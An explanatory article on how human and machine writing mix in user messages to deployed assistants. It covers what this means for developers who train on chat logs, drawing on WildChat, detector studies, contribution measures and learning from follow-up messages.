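# Mixed human and AI authorship in user inputs to deployed models

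## How human and machine writing mix in messages to deployed models

People often send AI assistants text that they wrote only in part. They paste in an answer from another chatbot and ask whether it is right, or they have a model tidy a draft before they submit it for comment. This isn't a problem when the assistant only has to reply. It becomes one when the developer later trains the model on these messages as samples of how people write and what people want, because a machine wrote some of the text.

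A language model turns a string of text into probabilities for the next word, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights before release by training the model first to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and then to give good answers. Some developers keep updating the weights while the model is in public use, continuously or in rounds, based on its interactions with users. Such a model is a *deployed learner*. The updates draw on the *interaction stream*, which consists of the logged messages, the model's replies, and the users' reactions to those replies, such as a thumbs-up or an annoyed correction.

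These streams are very large. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) puts the traffic on OpenAI's consumer product at 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users by July 2025. The streams are also usable for training with little preparation. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered the public free access to ChatGPT in exchange for the right to collect and publish the conversations. They then trained a small open model, Llama-2 7B, on the raw logs, without removing anything users might have pasted into them. The trained model averaged 6.35 on MT-bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades a chatbot's answers. That was slightly above the 6.26 of Llama-2 Chat, the official chat version of the same model, but well below GPT-4's own 8.99.

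### Which developers train on chats

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 2026), ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, sharing is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and users can switch it off. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats. By default, it also does not train on data from its business, enterprise, education and healthcare plans or on anything sent through the API, the interface through which other software calls the model.

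The opt-out has two exceptions. If a user who has opted out rates a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around that reply. That can include a long document the user pasted ten messages earlier, whether a person or an AI wrote it. OpenAI may also use sessions in Daybreak, a programme of trusted access for sensitive work, even when the general setting is off. OpenAI does not state on either page which parts of a conversation the model learns from, or whether the company separates typed text from pasted text.

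Other large American developers have similar arrangements. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some did not. The training data can include uploaded files, which are even less likely than typed messages to be the user's own writing.

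These terms change. In December 2024, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Clio*, which describes Anthropic's system for analysing usage, that the company did not train its generative models on user conversations by default. According to *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Anthropic began doing so in September 2025, with an opt-out. The six-company comparison also describes terms from 2025, and only OpenAI's terms above are current.

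### The forms that mixing takes

*Mixed authorship* means that both a person and a model contributed words, ideas or structure to a text. In messages to an assistant it comes about in several ways:

- A pasted answer from another assistant: a user copies a rival chatbot's tax advice and adds "is this right?"
- The model's own earlier answer, returned: a user pastes back last week's meal plan and asks for a version without dairy.
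- A polished draft: a user writes a cover letter, has a model smooth it, and submits the smoothed letter for critique.
- A translated message: a user composes a question in Vietnamese and sends a machine translation of it.
- A co-written prompt: a user has a model expand a rough idea into a page of instructions and sends the page.
- Templated or automated traffic: a script drops one job advertisement after another into a fixed instruction and submits each as if a person had typed it.

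A pasted answer usually stays a separate passage, with the user's own question before or after it, while polishing and translation mix both contributions within the same sentences. Users also contribute different things. Someone who sends a translation has supplied all of the meaning and perhaps none of the English words. In a co-written prompt, the goal is the user's, but the details may not be. The expanded instructions might specify five bullet points and a friendly tone because the user likes them, or because the drafting model puts them in every prompt it writes and the user didn't remove them.

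Chatbots write many prompts of that last sort. In WildChat-4.8M, a later and larger release of the WildChat logs, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found 145,547 conversations that open with the same request for the chatbot to act as a prompt generator for Midjourney, an image-making model, and turn the user's concept into a detailed image prompt. The chatbot's reply in each of those conversations is meant to be used as a user's prompt to Midjourney. If Midjourney's operators learn from what people type, they would see elaborate descriptions of lighting and composition that a language model wrote.

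Scripts send messages through consumer accounts as well as through the business and API channels, which carry most legitimate automation and which OpenAI excludes from training by default. Tamkin and colleagues describe a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude.ai to produce search engine spam until Anthropic discovered and banned it. Before the ban, every request from that network appeared in the logs as a user message, where a person's words would normally be.

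Users also send messages that other people wrote. Zhao and colleagues found many exact copies of jailbreak prompts that circulate on social media, which are texts designed to trick a chatbot into producing restricted material. One of them, "Do Anything Now", appeared 2,337 times from 531 users. A person presumably wrote the original, but for a developer trying to learn how users phrase things, the problem is the same as if a model had written it, because all 531 users copied the text from one source.

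### What a learner gets wrong without the origin

*Provenance* is the record of who or what produced a piece of text, and through which steps. The reply to a message rarely depends on it. If a user asks for the dairy to be removed from a meal plan, the task is the same whether a person or a model wrote the plan. But a learner also uses the message as evidence about people, and the value of that evidence depends heavily on where the words came from.

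Suppose a thousand people ask a deployed learner whether to rent or buy a home, and three hundred of them paste in a paragraph from the same popular assistant, which frames buying as "building equity". That framing came from one model, so a developer who counts each message as a separate observation will wrongly conclude that three hundred people think about housing in those terms. The messages show only that three hundred people found the paragraph worth showing to someone. They don't show agreement, since people paste answers they doubt as well as answers they like.

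The popular assistant whose text users paste into their messages may be an earlier version of the model being trained. Training the model to imitate those messages then pushes it towards what it already produced. To the developer, this would look like the public confirming the model's habits. The loop may not be detectable from the text alone, because the pasted paragraphs can be fluent, relevant and correct.

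This kind of echo, repeated over many rounds, can lead to *model collapse*, the loss of accuracy or variety that can follow when developers repeatedly train models on model-generated data. Each model learns from a limited sample of its predecessor's output, so unusual phrasings and minority views tend to disappear first, and later models cannot recover what their training text no longer contains.

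An interaction stream differs from that closed loop because users keep adding new text and choosing which machine passages to send, correct or complain about. A learner that discarded every message containing any machine writing would lose those choices along with the repeated machine text. It would also exclude everyone who can write to the model only through machine translation.

### How common mixed messages are

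No published study appears to have measured what share of the text in user messages came from a model. Existing figures measure related things, and judging how closely each one reflects that share takes some care.

The closest finding comes from Chatterji and colleagues, who sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. A language model sorted the messages into 24 categories by what the user was asking for, and no person read them. Five of the categories make up the topic Writing. Three of these (editing or critiquing provided text, translation, and generating an argument or summary) count as requests to modify text that the user supplied, and together they account for about two-thirds of Writing conversations. Writing fell from 36% of usage to 24% in the year to mid-2025. If the two-thirds share still held at the end of the period,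 roughly one message in six asked ChatGPT to work on supplied text.

That sixth is a rough estimate of one kind of opportunity for mixing. It could be too high, because a user can ask for an argument without supplying any text. It could also be too low, because the study counts a request to draft an email reply as personal communication, which it treats as new writing, even when the user has pasted in the email. The estimate also leaves out code, which people often paste, because code belongs to a different topic. The classifier's input was limited to 5,000 characters per message, so it included only part of the longest pastes.

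The larger gap is between supplied text and machine-written text, because the study's categories describe the task, not who wrote the material. David Deming, one of its authors, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that most of the "writing" consists of tasks such as summarising documents, critiquing op-eds, translating, or cutting 1,000 words to 800. An op-ed is normally written by a person other than the user. Supplied text thus has at least three possible sources: the user, another person, and a model. The two-thirds figure is not broken down by source.

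The sample used by Chatterji and colleagues is in one respect better suited to the present question than a survey of all usage, because it excludes deleted conversations, business plans, and users who had opted out of training. These exclusions limit a study of how people use ChatGPT, but they bring the sample closer to the data a deployed learner could learn from.

Message length is a weaker hint. User messages in the original WildChat averaged 296 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public log of real conversations. Zhao and colleagues report a spread around the WildChat average of more than five times the average itself, so a minority of messages must be very long. Few people type thousands of words into a chat box, so the longest messages probably contain pasted text. That text could be a novel chapter, a contract, a log file or a chatbot's essay.

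Hicke and Tomlinson call a conversation in WildChat-4.8M templated if its first 500 characters are identical to those of at least 100 conversations in the dataset. They found 774 such templates, which cover 39% of all conversations. The ten most frequent account for over 15%, and the most frequent, a set of rules for a chatbot persona in a gaming group, opens 200,698 conversations. Nine of those ten templates arrived in intense bursts after September 2024, a pattern typical of scripts. The exception, the Midjourney request, may largely reflect people copying a popular prompt by hand.

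The 39% measures repetition, not machine authorship. A person may have written each template, and the text that follows it may be a job advertisement that a person also wrote. Repetition still matters to a learner, as it did with the pasted paragraph about housing, because 200,698 copies of one instruction are closer to one observation than to 200,698. The definition is also strict, since it excludes templates whose opening words vary and prompts shorter than 500 characters. When Hicke and Tomlinson filtered out the templated conversations, the bursts shrank by more than half, but the volume of traffic was still abnormal.

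The 39% figure is not a reliable estimate for commercial assistants. WildChat offered free access to paid models without an account, which makes a service attractive to people running scripts. Its users are also unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson compared their mix of tasks with that of Microsoft's Bing Copilot users, using a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, where smaller means more alike. The distance was 0.34 for Copilot's occasional users and 0.26 for its most active ones. The Copilot data already excluded likely bot content, so the comparison gives no rate of automation for a mainstream product.

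Evidence from outside chat logs suggests that people readily use models to write to other people. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) surveyed 647 people in the United States in November 2024. In the preceding two weeks, 37.9% had used generative AI at least twice to write messages to others, and 1.2% had sent an AI-generated or AI-edited message every day. These figures are self-reported, and Chatterji and colleagues give reasons to distrust self-reports of AI use. The rate may be higher among paid workers on some tasks. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites an estimate that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, used language models for a text-summarising task.

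Neither number can be converted into a rate for chat messages, because people's reasons for using AI text differ. A crowd worker lets a model write the summary to save time, and the sender of a delicate email wants it to read well. Someone typing a question to an assistant has little of either motive, and often won't bother to correct a typo. But that person may paste in text to have it checked, shortened or explained, which the crowd worker has no reason to do. The first difference would lower the rate and the second would raise it, and nothing published so far indicates which effect is larger.

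When a user sends a model's earlier answer back to it, a developer that keeps its logs has both the original reply and the message that repeats it. The developer ought to be able to count this form of mixing by searching for the overlap. No developer seems to have published such a count.

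## Why a human-or-machine label fails for mixed text

A developer worried about machine text in the interaction stream could label each message human or machine and train only on the human ones. This works for a question someone typed from scratch, but not for a message like the following one.

A user who is deciding whether to buy a flat sends the deployed learner a 365-word message. She pasted the first 200 words, an argument for buying, from another assistant's answer. She drafted the next 120 words, about her savings, her job and how long she expects to stay in the city, and had a model polish them. She typed the last 45 words herself, saying that the advice seems strongly in favour of buying but she would rather stay free to move, and asking whether she is missing something.

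The message's *machine share*, the fraction of its words that a model wrote, depends on how the developer counts the polished paragraph. If the paragraph counts as human, the share is 200 words out of 365, or 55%. If it counts as machine, the share is 320 out of 365, or 88%. A developer who discards everything above 60% would keep the message on the first count but not on the second, and any other cut-off between 55% and 88% has the same problem. Dividing the paragraph's words between the two authors doesn't help much, because with the 60% cut-off the label changes once more than 19 of the 120 words are counted as machine.

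Better detection would not settle which of the two counts to use, because the developer in the example knows exactly who did what and still has no way to choose.

### Separable and entangled text

In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of mixed text. In *heterogeneous* mixed text, each passage has a single author, as when a person writes one paragraph and asks a model for the next, so in principle one can label every word human or machine. In *homogeneous* mixed text, editing has entangled the two contributions. Their example is a model paraphrasing a person's paragraph. Even if the model replaces every word with a synonym, every sentence still expresses the person's ideas, so neither label is right for any single word.

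The message about the flat contains both kinds of mixing. It has three separable passages, one of which is itself entangled. If the message is split into spans, meaning continuous stretches of text, the label works without a cut-off for 245 of the 365 words (45 human and 200 machine). It still fails for the other 120, which make up the polished paragraph, because splitting that paragraph into sentences or words only produces smaller pieces with the same problem.

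For entangled text, Thai and colleagues measure how much the editing changed the draft, which doesn't settle who the author is. Their *edit magnitude* is one minus the similarity between the person's draft $x$ and the edited version $y$, and ranges from 0 (identical) to 1. They also trained a detector to estimate this score from the edited text alone. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), a later paper on detecting AI text as models change, excludes AI-assisted writing, partly on the grounds that it is unclear at what point either the person or the model can validly claim primary authorship.

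One recent method does get something out of single words. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, align a human draft with its edited version and sort the words of the edited version into three groups. A word that survives from the draft scores 0, and a word with no counterpart in the draft scores 1. A word that replaces another scores higher the further its meaning in context has moved. They then separate the *scope* of the editing, $Q$, which is the proportion of words affected, from its *intensity*, $M$, which is the average size of the change among those words. The overall magnitude is the product:

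$$S = QM$$

If the polisher lightly edited 72 of the user's 120 words, with an average intensity of 0.3, then $Q$ is 0.6 and $S$ is 0.18. If it instead rewrote 24 words almost completely, at an intensity of 0.9, $Q$ falls to 0.2 but $S$ is still 0.18. In the second case, 96 words are exactly as she wrote them, which a developer would surely want to know. The trained detector uses only the edited text, and given one edited and one unedited word, it ranks the edited word higher 88.5% of the time.

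Word-level scores are useful for entangled text, but they locate edits, not authors. If the polisher changed "flat" to "apartment", the word is the model's, but it still refers to the home she is thinking of buying. Deletions are a worse problem because a deleted word has no position in the edited text, so Bao and colleagues give it no label. If the polisher cut "my partner disagrees" to make the paragraph flow, the scores would show no edit at that point, even though the paragraph now describes a different household.

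### Four questions inside one label

A developer who asks whether a text is "human" could be asking any of four questions. The first is who chose the words, which matters if the model is learning how people write. The second is who supplied the ideas, which matters if the model is learning what people know and what situations they are in. The third is whether the user endorses the text, which matters before anyone treats its claims as the user's own. The fourth is whether the text is evidence of a human preference, which matters if training is meant to move the model towards what people want.

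The three passages of the example give different answers:

| Passage | Who chose the words? | Who supplied the ideas? | Does she endorse it? | Is it evidence of what she wants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 typed words | The user | The user | Yes | Yes, directly |
| 120 polished words | The user and a model | Mostly the user | Probably, since she sent it as her own account | Yes, if the polishing kept her meaning |
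| 200 pasted words | Another assistant | Another assistant | No, she doubts it | Only through her reaction to it |

Researchers on AI-text detection have begun to separate the first two questions. *Decoupling Content and Expression* (2025) describes a text's content in plain language to remove the style, and separately keeps the style without the content. *D2C-Routing* (2026) uses four labels instead of two, one for each combination of human or AI content with human or AI expression. The typed words are human in both content and expression, the pasted words are AI in both, and the polished paragraph has human content and partly AI expression. The fourth combination, AI content in human expression, would arise if the user restated the other assistant's argument in her own words. A detector that looks for machine style would label that message human, and a learner would treat one model's argument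 for buying as the view of a member of the public.

Content and expression can't be separated cleanly, however. *Triospect* (2026), which also scores them separately, cites psychological studies suggesting that the two are partially separable when people write. Models make them harder to separate. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports an experiment on essays that people wrote in 2021, before language models were in wide use. Models given expert feedback on the essays and told to make only grammar edits still changed the meaning significantly. In another part of the work, extensive use of a model led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer. A model that did this while polishing the user's paragraph could turn her wish to stay mobile into a balanced remark about flexibility and stability. The neutrality result comes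 from extensive use, though, so it shows a risk of polishing but doesn't estimate the usual effect of light edits.

The last two questions are harder because the answer often isn't in the passage. In the example, the user's doubts about the 200 words she pasted appear only in the 45 she typed.

People can also fully endorse text that they didn't write. A tenant might have a model draft a complaint to his landlord, decide after reading it that it says exactly what he meant, and send it to the deployed learner for advice on next steps. "Machine" is the correct label for the wording, but a developer who discarded the text because of that label would lose a sincere statement of what the tenant wants. Human-written text can also be weak evidence about the person who sends it, as with the jailbreak prompt that WildChat users copied.

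### Measuring the person's share of the information

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, offer a number for one of these questions. They start from *surprisal*, which is high when a model finds a text improbable and low when it finds the text predictable. Call the person's input $x$ and the finished text $y$. The surprisal of the text without the input is $I(y) = -\log p(y)$, and with the input it is $I(y \mid x) = -\log p(y \mid x)$. To get these values, one runs the text through the model and multiplies the probabilities that the model gives each successive token. The human contribution is the part of the surprisal that the input removes, as a fraction of the whole:

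$$\varphi = \frac{I(x;y)}{I(y)} = \frac{I(y) - I(y \mid x)}{I(y)}$$

Suppose a model assigns a polished paragraph a surprisal of 400 units without the person's draft and 30 with it. Then $\varphi$ is 370/400, or about 0.93. If the person had supplied only a title, the surprisal might fall to 340, and $\varphi$ would be 0.15. Xie and colleagues found similar values in WildChat. A request to rewrite the opening of a story in the second person scored 0.929, because the user had supplied the story. A request for a 50-word description of an animal that is half elephant and half mouse scored 0.161.

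Human annotators agreed with the measure about which text had the larger human contribution in 97.4% of 1,000 pairs. Xie and colleagues selected only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, so the test left out close calls.

This answers the question of who supplied the ideas, or more precisely the information. The user's polished paragraph would score high even if the model had replaced many of her words, because nearly everything in it is predictable from her draft. Xie and colleagues say they measure only informational contribution, and they note that selecting and compiling AI output can itself be a significant creative act. Selection also provides much of the evidence about preferences. A user who generates ten versions of a paragraph and sends the one she agrees with has revealed something about what she wants, but $\varphi$ will still be low if her prompt was short.

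The measure also assumes that a person wrote $x$. If the user had asked a model to tidy the 200 pasted words, those words would be the input, and $\varphi$ would be high for a passage that no person wrote. Xie and colleagues therefore restrict this version to cases where the human input is available and reliable, which it seldom is when the text was polished in another application.

When a text's history is unknown, they instead estimate the minimum a person must have contributed for a model to plausibly have produced the text.

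$$\hat{\varphi} = \frac{I(y) + N \log \tau}{I(y)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $\tau$ is a threshold, which Xie and colleagues set at 0.65 for the Llama 3 model in their tests. An input counts as a plausible source only if the model, given that input, assigns the tokens a geometric mean probability above $\tau$. The formula can be rearranged as one minus a constant divided by the average surprisal per token, so the score depends only on how predictable the text is. Conventional human writing will score low, and Xie and colleagues report that some values in their experiments fell below zero. A developer who used this version as a training signal would favour unusual phrasing, whether a person or a model wrote it.

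### Binary detectors on lightly polished text

Most existing detectors produce a single score and a yes-or-no verdict, so researchers can test directly how they classify text like the polished paragraph. Saha and Feizi (2025) built a dataset called APT-Eval to do this in *Almost AI, Almost Human*. They took 300 texts that people had written before language models were in wide use, 50 each from blogs, emails, news, game reviews, paper abstracts and speeches. Five models polished each text under eleven instructions. Four named a degree of polishing, from "extremely minor" to "major", and seven named a percentage of words to change, from 1% to 75%. After removing versions whose meaning strayed too far from the original, Saha and Feizi had 14,713 polished texts. They ran these through twelve detectors, setting each detector's threshold for the best accuracy on the untouched human texts and 300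 fully AI-generated ones.

The table gives the share of texts that four of the detectors flagged as AI-generated, before and after extremely minor polishing by Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023:

| Detector | Untouched human text | After extremely minor polishing |
|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 6.8% | 52.3% |
| ZeroGPT | 3.7% | 32.3% |
| Pangram | 0% | 42.6% |
| GPTZero | 7.5% | 64.7% |

When models were told to make extremely minor edits, detectors flagged an average of 45% of the texts polished by Llama 2, compared with 25% to 32% for the other four models. The amount of editing under that instruction also varied by model. By one measure of vocabulary change, GPT-4o altered about twice as much as Llama 3.1 70B, yet the detector GLTR flagged around 40% of the texts from each.

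The detectors' verdicts barely depended on the amount of polishing. RoBERTa-large flagged 47.7% of texts with minor polishing and 52.0% of those with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% of texts when the polisher was instructed to change 1% of the words and 9.6% when it was instructed to change 75%. A developer therefore couldn't treat a flag from these detectors as a rough sign that a model wrote most of the text.

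Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, using 400 Arabic articles from 2020 or earlier, ten polishing models, and four requested levels of polishing. The best commercial detector, Originality.AI, correctly identified 92% of the untouched articles as human. After Mistral or Gemma-3 had polished the articles at the 10% level, it identified 12% of them as human.

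That is a large fall, but some models changed much more than the "10%" they were asked to. Almohaimeed and colleagues measured how many distinct words the two versions of an article shared, as a fraction of all the distinct words in the two combined. Swapping one word in ten gives a similarity of about 82%. Mistral's versions had a similarity of 65%, which corresponds to swapping roughly one word in five, and Gemma-3's had 45%, or more than one in three. By the paper's standard, a change is minor only if the similarity is above 60%, so the Mistral result still counts as evidence about slight polishing, but the Gemma-3 result doesn't. Claude 4 Sonnet followed its instructions most closely, with a similarity of 89%, and Originality.AI still identified 90% of its articles as human.

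The amount of change can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o changed the text slightly less than Mistral did (67% similarity) and accuracy on its versions was still only 23%. The exact figures are also less reliable because the team tested the commercial detectors by hand on 100 of the 400 articles, and Originality.AI's reported accuracies are identical at the 10% and 25% levels for all ten polishers, which is odd given that most of the texts had changed.

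Whether a detector is wrong to flag lightly polished text as AI depends on what the developer wants to know. Saha and Feizi call such flags false positives, but they are correct if the question is whether a model touched the text at all, even when the polishing was extremely minor. Thai and colleagues, three of whom work at the company that makes the detector Pangram, tested it on one set of human, AI-edited and AI-generated texts under two rules. When any AI editing counted as AI, the best threshold for Pangram's score was 0.001, and accuracy was 80.7%. When only fully generated text counted, the best threshold was 0.998, and accuracy was 92.3%. These thresholds are at opposite ends of the scale, and a developer can't tell from the texts which one to use.

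Newer detectors make fewer of these mistakes than APT-Eval found, because their makers train them to treat polished text as a third class. *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for scientific writing, flagged 90% to 100% of reviews written by a language model as AI-generated, but at most 3% of human reviews that a model had polished. Somebody still has to decide what to do with the third class, and its developers merge it with human writing in the public demonstration of *SnapJudge*.

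### The case for a simple label

That merger is defensible because some decisions have only two outcomes. A conference has to accept a peer review or send it back, and a teacher has to open a misconduct case or not. Any scale of machine involvement needs a cut-off before anyone can act on it. The cut-off can be arbitrary and still be useful, as speed limits are.

Merging categories into a human-or-machine label can also hide the errors that matter least. *Sem-Detect* (2026), which classifies peer reviews as human, AI-refined or AI-generated, misclassified 35.38% of human reviews as AI-refined but only 0.66% as AI-generated. A conference that allows AI polishing can ignore the first kind of error.

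The best version of this defence begins with a stated rule. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a scholarly body for research on language technology, lets peer reviewers use a model to polish their language but forbids them to have it write the substance. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoNUTS*, built a dataset of 315,535 reviews that sorts texts the way such a rule requires. It covers six ways of combining human and machine work, grouped into three classes by the source of the content:

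- Human: a person wrote the review, with or without machine translation or polishing afterwards.
- Mix: a model cut redundant parts from a person's review and added points that the person had missed.
- AI: a model wrote the review, and in some cases a second model paraphrased it.

The rule gives the label a definite meaning by basing it on one of the four questions, who supplied the ideas. The detector that Chen and colleagues trained on these classes scored 98.24% on a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, and it misclassified 1.31% of the Human reviews. Fast-DetectGPT, which was not trained on these classes, flagged 53.09% of the Human reviews as AI.

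Labelling AI-polished text as human relies on the doubtful assumption that polishing leaves the content unchanged. Chen and colleagues asked models to polish human reviews without altering the core meaning, and then labelled every result Human. The 98% shows that their detector can recover how someone produced a review, but not that the polished reviews still made the reviewer's points. The grammar-only edits in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* are a reason to doubt that they did. A conference can accept that doubt, because a reviewer who submits a polished review is responsible for whatever it contains. Nobody is responsible for a message to a chatbot in that way, and many users probably don't reread a polished paragraph before sending it.

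### From a label to a training weight

A conference has to accept or reject a whole review, but a developer training a model can count a passage at half strength by giving it a *training weight*, a number that scales how strongly an example, or part of one, affects the model's update. The argument that every decision needs a cut-off is therefore much weaker for training.

Either label works badly for the message about the flat. If the developer labels it human and keeps it all, the learner trains on 200 words of another assistant's argument as though a member of the public had written them. Labeling it machine and discarding it loses the 45 typed words, which are the message's best evidence of what the user wants. *CoCoNUTS* would accurately label the message Mix, but the developer would still have to decide what to do with Mix messages. The developer can avoid this problem by weighting each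 part separately, with the typed words at full weight, the pasted words near zero, and the polished paragraph somewhere between.

A cut-off also discards information that the developer already has. A 60% cut-off gives texts with machine shares of 59% and 61% different labels, but gives texts with 61% and 100% the same label.

There are still some reasons to use discrete labels. A few decisions about a message are all or nothing, such as whether to store it. Fine-grained weights are also useful only if the estimates behind them are accurate enough. When a purpose-built classifier mistakes a third of human reviews for AI-refined ones, a weight given to two decimal places is falsely precise, and three coarse levels may work just as well. An outside auditor would also find it easier to check three classes with written definitions than a continuous score.

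A single numerical weight doesn't separate the four questions either. A weight of 0.5 on the polished paragraph may be too high for teaching the model how people write, because many of the phrasings are the polisher's. The same weight may be too low for teaching it what people in her position have to consider, because the savings, the job and the plans are hers. The developer needs a weight for each purpose, and even separate weights aren't enough for the 200 pasted words. Those words should get almost no weight as a sample of human writing or as a statement of her wishes, but the model still has to read them to understand her complaint that the advice favors buying too strongly.

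## Which parts of a message a model learns from

A training weight scales an update, so the developer has to decide what kind of update the 200 pasted words about buying enter before choosing a weight for them. User text can be a *target*, which the model learns to produce; *context*, which the model reads while learning to produce something else, usually its reply; or *feedback*, which changes how the model answers without teaching it to write the feedback itself. An unnoticed machine-written passage does different harm in each role.

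The passage does the most direct harm when it is a training target, because training makes every word in it more likely. A developer might train on user messages deliberately, to build a model that simulates users, or accidentally, by training on whole conversations without marking who wrote what. The closest measurement of this harm comes from training on logged replies rather than user messages. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to reproduce replies that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had given to WildChat users. Its score fell from 81.9 to 73.2 on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, and from 58.1 to 51.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Some of the replies came from older models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations,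 so the result shows the harm of imitating poor text. Training on text pasted from a stronger assistant might raise the scores and still teach the model nothing about how people write.

A pasted machine-written passage does less harm as context than as text the model is trained to produce. A loss mask stops the model from learning to produce the passage, but training still makes the reply more likely after similar text. If the reply opens with "since you want to build equity", the model learns to attribute the machine's argument to the person who pasted it.

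When training uses a machine-written passage as feedback, the model's answers change to suit feedback that no person wrote. The amount of damage depends on how the training method turns a user's reaction into an update.

### Learning from follow-up messages

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening and colleagues split each conversation into overlapping triples $(x, y, o)$, where $x$ is the history up to and including the user's latest request, $y$ is the model's reply, and $o$ is the user's next message. Each follow-up serves as feedback on the reply before it, then becomes part of the context for the reply after it. The method uses no ratings and no separate model to score replies.

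In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet." The user writes back, "I said YES or NO only." The method then works as follows:

1. It records the probability that the model gave each token of its reply when it had seen only $x$.
2. It shows the same model $x$ again, with $o$ added as a future user message that should guide the answer, and records the probability of each token of the old reply under this *hindsight* prompt.
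3. It compares the two probabilities for each token $y_i$:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

4. It changes the weights so that tokens with a positive $A_i$ become more likely after $x$ alone, and tokens with a negative $A_i$ become less likely.

Here $\pi$ stands for the model's probabilities and $y_{<i}$ for the part of the reply before token $i$. Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.6 before the complaint and 0.03 after it. Its $A_i$ is then $\log(0.05)$, or about −3, which strongly discourages the model from continuing past the first word. If the probability of "YES" went from 0.7 to 0.8, its $A_i$ would be about 0.13, and the model would barely change at that token.

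This is *self-distillation*. In ordinary distillation, one model learns to match the probabilities of a stronger one, while here the stronger one is the same model with the follow-up in view. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the token-by-token update equals, on average, the update that minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big)$$

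where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and the hindsight side stays fixed during each update. No term in this loss rewards the model for writing $o$.

They trained four small models on WildFeedback, a subset of about 20,000 WildChat conversations selected for signs of feedback such as complaints and requests for revision. Some 14,000 of these contained a follow-up, which gave about 50,000 triples. As a check, they also trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen at random:

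| Test | Qwen3-8B before | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (a model judges answers) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, maths and code | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but appear on all five tests when the conversations are rich in feedback. Other models improved less consistently. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on maths and code, and two versions of Olmo3-7B improved only slightly. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the logged replies, so the trained models were re-scoring text they hadn't written. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the update a biased approximation.

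### When a model wrote the follow-up

A user might take the deployed learner's reply to another assistant, ask for a critique, and paste the critique back as the next message. The hindsight prompt then presents the critique as the user's own words. If the other assistant recommended headings and a warmer opening, training lowers the probability of the tokens in a plain reply and moves the learner towards the other assistant's preferences.

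The theory behind the method leads to the same conclusion. Under idealised assumptions, including that people choose follow-ups according to how much they value them, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the expected log-ratio for a whole reply is

$$\mathbb{E}_o\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, o)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y)$$

where $r$ is the hidden value that the user places on the reply and $Z$ is a normalising term. The method therefore raises $r$ without anyone having to measure it. But $r$ belongs to whoever chose $o$. When another assistant chose the content of the follow-up, the learner is maximising that assistant's preferences.

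A pasted rival answer could do more harm than a critique. If the user writes "here is what the other one said" and pastes 300 words, the hindsight prompt contains a complete alternative with an instruction to use it as a guide. Training should then raise the probability of words in the old reply that agree with the alternative and lower the probability of those that depart from it. The learner would drift towards the rival's answer, even though the developer never chose it as a target.

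The method has some protection against noise. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that $A_i$ was close to zero for follow-ups unrelated to the reply, such as a request for 27 × 4 after an email draft. This wouldn't filter out a pasted critique, which is meant to be relevant to the reply. They also note that the method can't by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones.

The experiments did not compare human follow-ups with machine-written ones, but models wrote every follow-up in the personalisation tests. Qwen3-8B simulated a user who wanted concise, casual, beginner-friendly summaries. The trained Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges and over 95% after 200. Qwen3-8B also judged the comparisons using the same description of the user, so the percentages partly measure agreement with one model's interpretation of that description.

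Those tests resemble a case where a person has a model phrase their complaint, because the researchers chose the preference and the model only worded it. The tests don't cover critiques whose content came from the other assistant.

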